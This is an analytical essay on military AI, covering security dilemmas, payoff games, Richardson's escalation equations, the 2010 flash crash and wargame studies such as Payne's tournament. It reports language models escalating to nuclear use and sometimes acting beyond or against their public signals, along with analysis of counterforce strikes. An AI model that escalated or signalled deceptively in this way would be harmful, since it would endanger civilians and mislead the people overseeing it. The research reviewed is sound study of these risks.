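A state's choice to close the loop also affects its rivals. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and their responses may leave all of them worse off. Suppose a state fears a surprise attack, so it lets its coastal missile batteries fire without approval. Its neighbour can see that the batteries could now fire sooner, but it can't see the code that restricts them to defence. The neighbour then lets its own batteries fire without approval too, and both countries have less time to sort out a false alarm.

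The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Software is hard to tell apart in this way. A state can count its rival's tanks and aircraft, Scharre told Rodriguez, but it has no good way to compare two swarming algorithms without fighting. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that military AI can create a security dilemma even if the competition isn't an arms race, because neither side knows how the other will use it.

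### A game with two states

Whether one state's choice forces the other's depends on how much each outcome is worth. Suppose two rivals each choose between closing a loop and keeping a person in it. If both keep a person in the loop, each gets 3. A state that closes alone gets 3.5 and leaves its rival with 1. If both close, neither gains an advantage and each gets 2. Any state that closes its loop also loses an amount c to unreliability, which covers wrong targets, lost equipment and attacks on friendly forces.

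| | B restrains | B closes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 3.5 − c |
| **A closes** | A gets 3.5 − c, B gets 1 | A gets 2 − c, B gets 2 − c |

If B restrains, A does better by restraining too when c is above 0.5, because 3 is then more than 3.5 − c. If B closes the loop, A does better by restraining when c is above 1, because 1 is then more than 2 − c. The following values of c show the three possible results.

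| c | A closes, B restrains (restraint would give A 3) | A closes, B closes (restraint would give A 1) | Best choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | Close, whatever B does |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 | Do the same as B |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 | Restrain, whatever B does |

Below 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by closing the loop, whatever the other does, so both close it and get 1.8 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Between 0.5 and 1, the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the other not to run off after a hare. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both close the loop, because in either case neither gains by changing course alone. Above 1, a state does better by holding back even if its rival closes the loop.

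In the middle range, A's choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B closing the loop. On average, restraint is worth 3 − 2p to A and closing is worth 3.5 − c − 1.5p, where c is the loss from unreliable software. Restraint is better as long as p is below 2c − 1, so A has to trust B more as the software becomes more reliable and c falls. When c is 0.8, A can accept up to a 60% chance that B will close the loop. When c is 0.6, it can accept only 20%.

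Beliefs about reliability matter as much as reliability itself. Suppose that the true cost is 0.8, but a contractor has convinced A's government that it is 0.3. A closes the loop because it expects to do better that way whatever B does. B knows the true cost and would have preferred mutual restraint, but once A has closed, B gets 1.2 by closing and 1 by holding back, so it closes too. Both end up with 1.2 instead of 3 because A believed the contractor's estimate. If the true cost were 1.2, B would do better to hold back even after A had closed.

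Mutual restraint is also more feasible if the states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. At a cost of 0.2, a state that breaks the restraint gains 0.3 in the first round. If its rival then closes its own loop permanently, the first state loses 1.2 in every later round. Restraint can hold if each state values the next round at least 20% as much as the present one, but only if the rival notices that the first state has closed its loop.

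*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, presents talks about lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These labels are reasonable for a test, but they follow from the payoffs its designers chose. If closing the loop alone were worth 5, for instance, and the loss from lower reliability were 1.5, a state would get 3.5 by closing against a restrained rival and only 0.5 if both closed. Each state would want to be the only one to close, as in the game of chicken, and might rush to do so first. Which game states are in therefore depends partly on how much one could gain over its rivals.

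### Does competition push people out?

Scharre argues that competition could remove people from military decisions even if no military wants that. If one side speeds up its decisions, its rivals have to speed up to survive, and eventually the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene. He compares this to financial markets, where trading firms adopted algorithms that act in milliseconds because slower firms lost money. Scharre often quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster.

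In the game, the answer depends on how bad the machines' decisions are. If they waste so many weapons and hit so many of their own troops that c is above 1, the United States should keep people making the decisions and leave its competitors to bear the losses from their machines' errors. Work's question is hard only if speed makes up for the errors. It clearly does when a ship is under missile attack, but it may not in an air campaign where the aircraft take 40 minutes to arrive.

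Governments plausibly feel pressure to match a rival's military AI, but it doesn't follow that matching is their best choice, or that they will match the particular step of removing a person from the loop. A 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one country develops new military AI, others feel they must rapidly match it.

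Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, says there is no AI arms race, and he told Rodriguez that AI made up only about 1% of the American defence budget. He instead calls the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the military that works out how to use the technology, not necessarily the one that gets it first. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, also object to the term and argue that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

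These objections are about spending, but Scharre worries about the pressure for speed, which a defence budget doesn't measure. The 1% figure also predates Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy and the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Scharre can consistently deny there is an arms race and still fear that people will lose control.

The words matter because they affect what governments believe. Scharre warns that states which think they are in a race may cut corners on testing. In the game, less testing raises the expected losses from unreliable software, because more faults go undiscovered, and it also leads the government to underestimate those losses. A state could then close a loop that it would have left open if it had tested the software properly.

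### Which payoffs fit the evidence?

States behave differently from one task to another, so no single value of c fits every task. For missile defence at sea, the reliability cost is low and a ship may be sunk if the loop stays open. Dozens of countries have closed that loop. A gun with a range of only a few kilometres also does little harm to a neighbour's security, so the neighbour's payoff hardly falls from 3, and neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt describes the situation well.

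The evidence suggests that states see serious drawbacks to automating nuclear launch. According to Burr and Savranskaya, nearly all the former Soviet officials in the American interviews said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. That belief gave the Soviet Union a very strong reason to automate, yet if Surikov is right, Akhromeev still turned down the automatic trigger. Americans have known about Perimeter since at least 1993 and have not built a copy, probably in part because their submarines are secure enough that an automatic system would add less.

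Official statements also suggest that rivals need not follow, but promises are easy to make, so they are weaker evidence than the decades in which the United States did not copy Perimeter. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. But the states have not agreed on what human control means, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could still raise the prospect of handing launch decisions to AI.

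Campaign loops and attacks on land are harder to judge. The United States, China and Ukraine have automated much of the work around the decision to strike, but as far as outsiders can tell, a person still makes that decision. This fits a reliability cost above 1, at which each state would keep a person in the decision whatever its rivals did, but it also fits a cost between 0.5 and 1, at which each state does so only because it expects the others to. If one state openly removed the approval step, its rivals' responses would show which range is right, but no state has. Work's question does suggest that a senior American official thought the United States might have to follow a rival that did.

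The direction of change seems clearer. Suppose better software lowers the reliability penalty of a campaign loop from 1.2 to 0.8 and then to 0.4. At 1.2, each state keeps people in the loop out of self-interest. At 0.8, it does so only if it trusts its rival enough, and at 0.4, it has no reason to do so in a single round. Engineers who fix the faults in these systems therefore remove one good reason states have had to hold back.

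## What happens when two such systems face each other?

Suppose two rival states each let software set the readiness of the missile batteries along their border. Each system measures the other side's readiness and adjusts its own, so each side's adjustments become the other's input. The two closed loops form one larger loop, which neither state designed or tested. Both systems can follow their instructions exactly and still push each other to a level of alert that neither government wanted.

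### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described this kind of process between the world wars with two equations for arms races:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms or alert, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each side raises its level in response to the other's. The numbers a and b measure how strongly restraints, such as the cost of staying on alert, lower the first and second state's levels. The terms g and h represent standing grievances, which would make a state arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

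The levels settle only if ab is greater than kl, that is, if restraint outweighs reaction. If the two states are alike, a must be greater than k, and both then settle at g/(a − k). With a grievance (g) of 10 and a restraint (a) of 1, a reaction (k) of 0.5 gives a level of 20, and a reaction of 0.9 gives a level of 100. At 1.1 the levels rise without limit. A pair of systems can therefore be stable and still settle at a dangerously high level of alert.

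The same idea is simpler when the sides take turns. If each reply is 1.1 times the size of the last move, the twentieth reply is about 6.7 times the size of the original move, whereas with a ratio of 0.9 it is about 0.12 times. The arithmetic is the same whether the replies take twenty days or twenty seconds, but in twenty days a government can notice the pattern and call its rival.

Two systems can escalate even if neither is programmed to outdo its opponent. If both are set to match the other side exactly, but each overestimates what it sees by 10%, every reply is 1.1 times the last move. Testing one system alone may not reveal the problem. Suppose A always answers with 0.9 times what it receives, while B answers with 1.2 times. Each full round multiplies the intensity of the exchange by 1.08, so it doubles in about nine rounds, even though tests of A alone would show it always de-escalating.

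Two booksellers' pricing programs did this on Amazon in 2011. One set its price for a biology textbook about flies at 0.998 times its competitor's price, and the other set its own at 1.27 times the first's. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the pattern and watched the price climb to more than $23 million.

Richardson's equations reduce a confrontation to one number per side, but real escalation also has thresholds. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons could attack infrastructure that nuclear forces depend on and so provoke nuclear retaliation. The attacking system might record only that it had hit another radar station, while the other side saw the strike as the start of a nuclear war. Late measurements increase the danger, as they do in a single loop.

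### The flash crash

Stock markets have already had a fast spiral between automated systems. On 6 May 2010 American share prices, already down that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report, American regulators traced the fall to a program selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster.

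Researchers disagree about how much that program was to blame, but in the regulators' account each piece of software worked roughly as intended. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied.

Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates in the same way, and he told Rodriguez that war has no good equivalent of the market's circuit breaker. The exchange could pause every trader at once, and the exchanges afterwards cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No authority can make both armies pause, and losses such as a sunk ship can't be undone.

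A state could still build a circuit breaker into its own system. In the example where each reply is 1.1 times the last move, a freeze by one side would end the spiral, because the other side would reply once more and then have nothing new to answer. But a hostile rival could attack during the freeze, whereas no trader can trade while an exchange is closed. Each state would therefore prefer both breakers to trip together. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

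### Wargames before 2026

Researchers have used wargames to look for spirals of this kind because they have no real cases to study. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a game in which people commanded forces with many autonomous systems in a future Asian crisis. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines may be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempts to calm a crisis. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

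Four years later, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human players with language models. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The game had no nuclear options, but the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are long out of date.

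### Payne's nuclear tournament

The best-known later experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February, describes games in which two models each led an invented nuclear power. The two powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

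Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own forecasting ability. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was. In the decision phase, it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

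At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Threats of strategic nuclear strikes, which target cities, occurred in 76%. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7% of moves.

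Threats mostly failed. The opponent stepped down 25% of the time after a move at the nuclear level, which could be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. After actual nuclear use, it stepped down in only 4 of 28 cases, by one of Payne's counts.

How far a game escalated seemed to depend on which models were paired, as Richardson's equations would suggest. In a scenario where allies were watching to see whether a leader would back down, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear strike on a homeland military base. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. But Payne ran each pairing only once in that scenario, so luck could explain some of the difference.

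GPT-5.2 also played differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline scenarios also had different and often higher stakes, such as the survival of the regime, so Payne acknowledges that he can't fully isolate the effect of the deadline.

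### What the tournament can and cannot show

The scoring rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A strategic nuclear threat counted in full only after one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The score had no separate penalty for civilian deaths. A model that made concessions would normally lose territory, so the eight unused options are weaker evidence that the models can't compromise than they first seem.

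Some of the prompts pushed in the same direction. One scenario included the statement that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Another described the destruction of the regime and included the line "all options must be considered". One of the two leaders was profiled as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Once a side was acting at the nuclear level, each of its actions had a 5% to 15% chance of being raised by one to three steps, and only that side knew the increase was unintended. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that accidents could only escalate. Accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear action. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in the third.

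The 95% figure also depends on counting games instead of decisions. According to the same critic, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its moves. An average game had about 31 moves. If each move had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. A system that rarely chooses a nuclear strike in any single decision can therefore still be likely to choose one during a crisis, and a faster system makes more decisions each day.

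The result is still useful, because all three models played under the same rules and behaved differently, so the rules can't explain everything. But Payne had no human players in the same game, and people who know that nobody will die may also use nuclear weapons to win. A deeper problem may be that models don't understand "stakes" as people do, a possibility that Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) attributes to a researcher named Zhao.

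Leo Keay, who builds on Payne's work, thinks such abstract games offer limited insight into real crises. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he describes hundreds of runs of more concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, in which a model had to explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use tended to come when one side was about to lose the regional war, and it usually stayed limited. These results support Payne's finding that models will use nuclear weapons, but not the idea that they usually go on to all-out war.

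In some open-ended games, a language model also acts as referee, deciding what each action causes. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that the referee can then introduce escalation that no player chose. Payne avoided this by using fixed rules, although his rules had their own bias. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two AI-led nuclear powers with a border dispute, and they answer "We Don't Know" in the title of their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

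### The same model in three tests

Later studies used different designs, some with newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and repeated each question five times. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, though some threatened it in about a fifth of them. Each question called for a single decision and no opponent responded, so escalation could not spiral.

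*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the opposite extreme, with nine models advising a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against a defenceless opponent. Launching always won, retaliation was impossible, and the prompt didn't mention civilians. All three studies included GPT-5.2, and its behaviour varied enormously between them.

| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it used nuclear weapons |
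|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in a crisis, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against an opponent | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory wins | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One decision that wins the game if it launches | 93–100% of runs |

The percentages measure different things, but they vary too widely to support a claim about GPT-5.2's general tendency to use nuclear weapons. An army that tested the model in one setting would learn little about how it would behave in another.

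Even within one test, small changes can affect a model's choices. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese when its side was already winning comfortably. In English, the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was ahead or level, but launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time on average when advising North Korea, and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the states' real doctrines.

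An informal test of newer models found a similar asymmetry. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play both sides of the same confrontation between China and the United States. Sonnet struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. Sonnet generally tended to treat nationalities differently, while the larger Opus 5.5 did not. If two states bought the same model, one state's system could therefore react more strongly than the other's, and neither state would learn this by testing only its own side.

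Payne doesn't expect governments to hand over launch authority. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*. He is more concerned with models that advise human strategists. If staffs on both sides approve what their software suggests without much checking, each system can still end up reacting to actions the other recommended.

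### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. His orders were to report an attack to his superiors, who might then have retaliated. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

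A calculation would have supported Petrov's "funny feeling" that the alarm was false. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm would then have about a 1% chance of being real. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would start with as few as five missiles, but most false alarms showed that few, the chance that this alarm was real would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

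Petrov had what a real check requires, including independent knowledge and the freedom to refuse. In Richardson's terms, he set his side's reaction to zero. He had minutes to do so, but two systems that exchange moves every second could make hundreds of replies in that time.

The case is weaker evidence about human judgement in general. Petrov could pass on a warning but could not launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, especially when ground radars detected no missiles. Another officer might have followed the procedure. Five years later, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner despite having accurate data on it. A simple program would have reached Petrov's conclusion if its designers had thought to include a rule that treated warnings of very small attacks as suspect.

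Scharre asks what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. One of Payne's scenarios, in which the models received a warning that the enemy might launch a nuclear strike within hours, gives a partial answer. In one game, Claude noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and began by returning its forces to their original positions. In another, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn.

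### Could machines be steadier?

The best reason to think machines could make a confrontation safer is that, unlike people, they don't panic, take offence or get tired. A program that always responds with 0.9 times the intensity of what it receives will do so late at night and after its own side has lost a ship. GPT-5.2's long game against itself shows that two language models can also avoid a spiral of escalation, at least when no deadline is approaching.

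Machines could in principle also signal more precisely, by doing exactly what their owners have announced. Language models have not done this reliably. In Payne's tournament, Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had signaled a little under three-quarters of the time, and Gemini only half the time. Claude usually matched its signals when little was at stake, but when it took stronger action, it usually went beyond what it had signaled.

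Language models are also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues ran each question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of escalation cases. In 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Engineers can reduce this randomness, but even a model that always gives the same answer to the same words may answer differently when someone rephrases the question. Simple rule-based software is easier to predict, but it can be easier for an enemy to exploit.

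Software might not remove panic either. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and make their blind spots worse. Software that is immune to panic and produces more options in less time may not help as long as a frightened president still makes the final decision.

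AI has a more promising role in surveillance. Scharre points out that it could make surprise attacks harder by revealing preparations, much as better American intelligence and satellite imagery exposed Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A state that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to respond immediately to every ambiguous move, so its reaction in Richardson's equations is weaker. Payne's critic on LessWrong suggests another stabilising use, an AI that could veto an escalation but never start one. A mistaken veto would do less harm if the state could still retaliate later.

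But a steady system may still face an unsteady one. If a rival answers every move with one 1.2 times as large, a system has to answer with moves less than about 0.83 times as large for the exchange to die down. Its government would have to accept a lower level of readiness than its rival's throughout the crisis, without knowing whether the rival's software would keep to the same rule.

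## How much military advantage could a state gain?

A closed loop can help a state use its existing forces better, but the largest predicted advantages would come from AI that invents new ones. A simple model developed by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester during the First World War gives a rough estimate of the gain from better use. It applies to battles in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit, and it defines a side's fighting strength as the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Terminal guidance made Ukrainian attack drones about five times as likely to hit. If every unit in an army became five times as effective, the army could fight an enemy 2.2 times its size on equal terms, because 2.2 squared is about 5. That advantage would win many battles, but a rival could offset it by fielding more units or copying the software.

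A decisive strategic advantage is a much larger lead, one that lets a state impose its will on all the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of dominance. At "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue its rivals with new drones or cyberweapons, but the rivals can still threaten nuclear retaliation. At "strategic monopoly", it can defeat their nuclear forces too. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly be decisive, because a rival that can still destroy cities can refuse to give in.

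### The case for a very high ceiling

Some AI forecasters ask what would happen if one state had weapons twenty years ahead of its rivals'. That state might have swarms of cheap drones, guns that aim themselves, and software that combines data from every sensor into one picture and gives many of the orders. At $10,000 each, a thousand drones would cost about as much as one tank. To produce this lead, AI would only have to do twenty years of ordinary engineering in much less time.

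The argument that AI could give one state military dominance has four premises. AI must speed up the whole path from an idea to a working weapon, factories must then build the weapon in large numbers, rivals must fail to catch up in the meantime, and victory in battle must bring political control. The last premise failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology than its enemies and still didn't get the government it wanted. In Ukraine, both armies have drones, which have transformed the war without giving either side dominance. The Ukrainian legislator Roman Kostenko told The New York Times in 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties.

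*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers at OpenAI, describes an even larger lead. It presents a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and rely on being hard to find. Before the last of them began its first patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what the submarine's designers could have expected by the time it retired.

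Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates. The tenfold figure is also demanding. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole programme speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The stages of a weapons programme that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole programme can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose that design and analysis make up 60% of a ten-year programme, and that AI does them 100 times faster. The programme still takes about four years, because building and testing the weapon takes four years. To make the whole programme ten times faster, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work, including sea trials and factory construction.

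Even a tenfold acceleration in research might leave little time to exploit a lead. Suppose one state achieves it seven months before its rival. In those seven months it does 70 months' worth of research at the old pace while the rival does seven, which puts it more than five years ahead. But once the rival also works ten times faster, it needs only about six months to reach the point where the leader was when the rival sped up. The leader would have to turn its discoveries into an arsenal before then. To get twenty years ahead of a rival working at the old pace, a state would need a head start of about 2.2 years.

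*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay by pimpale, connects an AI lead most directly to a strategic monopoly. A counterforce strike attacks an enemy's weapons instead of its cities, and a disarming one leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. The essay imagines a surprise attack by the United States or China in the mid-2030s. In peacetime most of the victim's missiles, bombers and mobile launchers are at known bases, so the attacker mainly has to find a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast or from orbit could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. The attacker's missile defences would then have to stop any surviving missiles launched in retaliation.

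The plan depends on AI making satellites, sensors and interceptors far cheaper, on the victim staying at low alert, and on the state keeping its lead in AI. The essay estimates that a state would need two to five years to build these forces once its lead was large enough. It puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. That lead would therefore have to grow, perhaps because better AI helps its owner build even better AI.

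### Which limits would better AI remove?

Seven limits stand between capable software and a decisive advantage. Better AI would weaken most of them without removing them.

| Limit | Effect of better AI | How lasting it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions and factories | Shifts it from design to production | Firm for years, unless robots can build factories |
| Missing and deceptive data | Shifts it, by drawing more from each sensor | Partly firm |
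| Adversaries who adapt | Shifts it in favour of whoever adapts faster | Firm while rivals have similar AI |
| Testing systems that change | Mostly leaves it | Firm for broad authority, weaker for narrow tasks |
| Judgement about aims | Leaves the choice of aims, takes over much of the analysis | Firm |
| Organisations that can't absorb AI | Shifts it, as software becomes easier to use | Temporary |
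| Private suppliers | Leaves it | Temporary for the United States and China, longer for others |

### Munitions and factories

Faster targeting uses up weapons faster. Suppose an army has 10,000 guided missiles and makes 100 a month. If it fires 200 a day, its stock lasts about seven weeks. If better software lets it fire 400 a day, the stock lasts less than four weeks. After that, it can fire only the three or so it makes each day, however good its software is.

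Better software can reduce the number of missiles an army wastes. If an army with 10,000 missiles wastes 40% of them on decoys, wrecks and unimportant targets, and software cuts that to 20%, it gets 8,000 useful hits instead of 6,000. This one-time gain of a third is valuable, but a rival with more factories adds more missiles to its stock than the army does every month.

AI could also design missiles that are easier to make, find faults on production lines and coach unskilled workers through complicated tasks. The limit would weaken much further if robots could build the factories and then more robots. Even then, if robot factories started with 1% of the capacity a state needed and doubled it every year, they would take nearly seven years to reach 100%. If they doubled it every month, they would take less than seven months, but nobody has shown that heavy industry can grow nearly that fast.

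### Missing data and enemies who adapt

Better AI can help a military learn more from the data it already has. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* describes combining Russian phone records, radio signals and satellite radar images into a picture that helps commanders act faster than the enemy. Pruet and colleagues think AI might also infer secrets that nobody has leaked, such as what a cabinet probably discussed, from patterns in public behaviour. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told them that enemies could use AI this way to find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

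But software can't recover a fact that left no trace. A submarine that stays silent and changes course at random leaves even a clever analyst little evidence. Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) points out that machine predictions get worse when data are sparse, as they are for nuclear war, or when an enemy has manipulated the data.

Decoys show how better AI shifts this limit. Suppose a state hides 100 missile launchers among 900 convincing fakes. An attacker that can't tell them apart has to hit all 1,000 objects. If new software recognises 90% of the fakes and never mistakes a real launcher for one, the attacker has to hit only 190. The defender can respond with better fakes, or with 8,100 more of the old ones, which would bring the total back to 1,000. Which side gains depends on what the fakes cost, and inflatable ones are cheap.

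An enemy's countermeasure can be much simpler than the weapon it defeats. Russia and Ukraine hang nets over supply roads to catch attack drones. Engineers can respond with a drone that cuts nets, and a fast learning loop helps them develop it sooner. Pimpale argues that a leader in AI would keep winning this contest because it could develop each response faster. The argument is convincing for software, which an army can update overnight, but less so when the attacker needs a new factory to overcome a defense as simple as a net.

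Pruet and colleagues suggest that planning ability might bring a more sudden advantage. If one side's software can reliably look twelve decisions ahead and the other's only eight, the first side can set traps that close after ten. A small improvement in planning would then create options that the enemy can't foresee. This works in chess because both players see the whole board, but in war each step also requires a forecast. If each forecast is right 90% of the time, a ten-step plan unfolds as expected only about 35% of the time. Software that replans after every step can do better, but the enemy can also escape before the trap closes.

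### Testing a system that keeps changing

A state can use its software's abilities only as far as it trusts them. Suppose a commander wants to be 95% confident that a planning agent makes a disastrous mistake less than once in 1,000 missions. Testers would need to run about 3,000 realistic missions in a row without such a mistake, which would take 300 days at ten missions a day. If the agent's memory has changed its behaviour by the second month, much of the evidence will be about how the agent used to behave.

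A simulator can run the 3,000 missions in an afternoon, but only against an enemy its designers imagined. AI can help by inventing harder scenarios and searching for faults. But a more capable agent may be harder to test, because it can choose its own sources, tools and helpers, which gives it more ways to go wrong.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and found that they depend on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. Testers assume, for example, that they know the limits of what a system might do, that it will behave the same way when they repeat a test, and that parts that work separately will work together. When these assumptions fail, a system can pass every required test without the army learning how it will behave in the field.

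Narrower claims are easier to support. Testers might show that an agent stays within a defined mission, that separate software blocks certain actions, or that its results vary by no more than a known amount. Richard and colleagues also suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and continuing to check the system in service. An army that followed this advice could let an agent move reconnaissance drones within one sector for a month, but it would have little basis for letting the agent run a whole war. This limit holds back a careful state more than a reckless one, which could skip the tests and gain an advantage until its system failed seriously.

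### Who decides what the war is for?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI makes human judgement more important in war. They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier. A decision also needs data and a judgement about how much each outcome matters. As prediction gets easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable, and enemies have more reason to attack both.

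An example shows how prediction differs from judgement. Suppose software estimates a 70% chance that a lorry carries missiles and a 30% chance that it carries civilians. If a government considers sparing the missiles and killing the civilians equally bad, it should strike. If it considers killing the civilians three times as bad, it should hold fire, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. Better software can move the estimate closer to 0% or 100%, which makes the judgement matter less for that lorry, but it can't work out from pictures of the lorry how bad the government considers each mistake.

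Johnson's argument concerns the "orient" step, where Boyd thought culture, experience and earlier decisions shape how people interpret what they observe and therefore what they look for next. Johnson concludes that software trained on past patterns can't replace a commander's understanding of a new situation, especially when an enemy is reacting to every move. On this account, automation helps most when the data are good and the judgement is clear and predictable. Phalanx meets both conditions, but a campaign to make a government surrender usually meets neither.

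Johnson now looks wrong to have argued, going further than Goldfarb and Lindsay, that AI could not effectively or reliably help people understand a strategic situation and make predictions about it. Pruet and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts. AI has also become far better at long and unfamiliar work. Pimpale expected agents to complete tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models already succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI has also proved famous mathematical conjectures that experts had failed to prove for decades, so the old objection that it only recombines what it has read is no longer very convincing.

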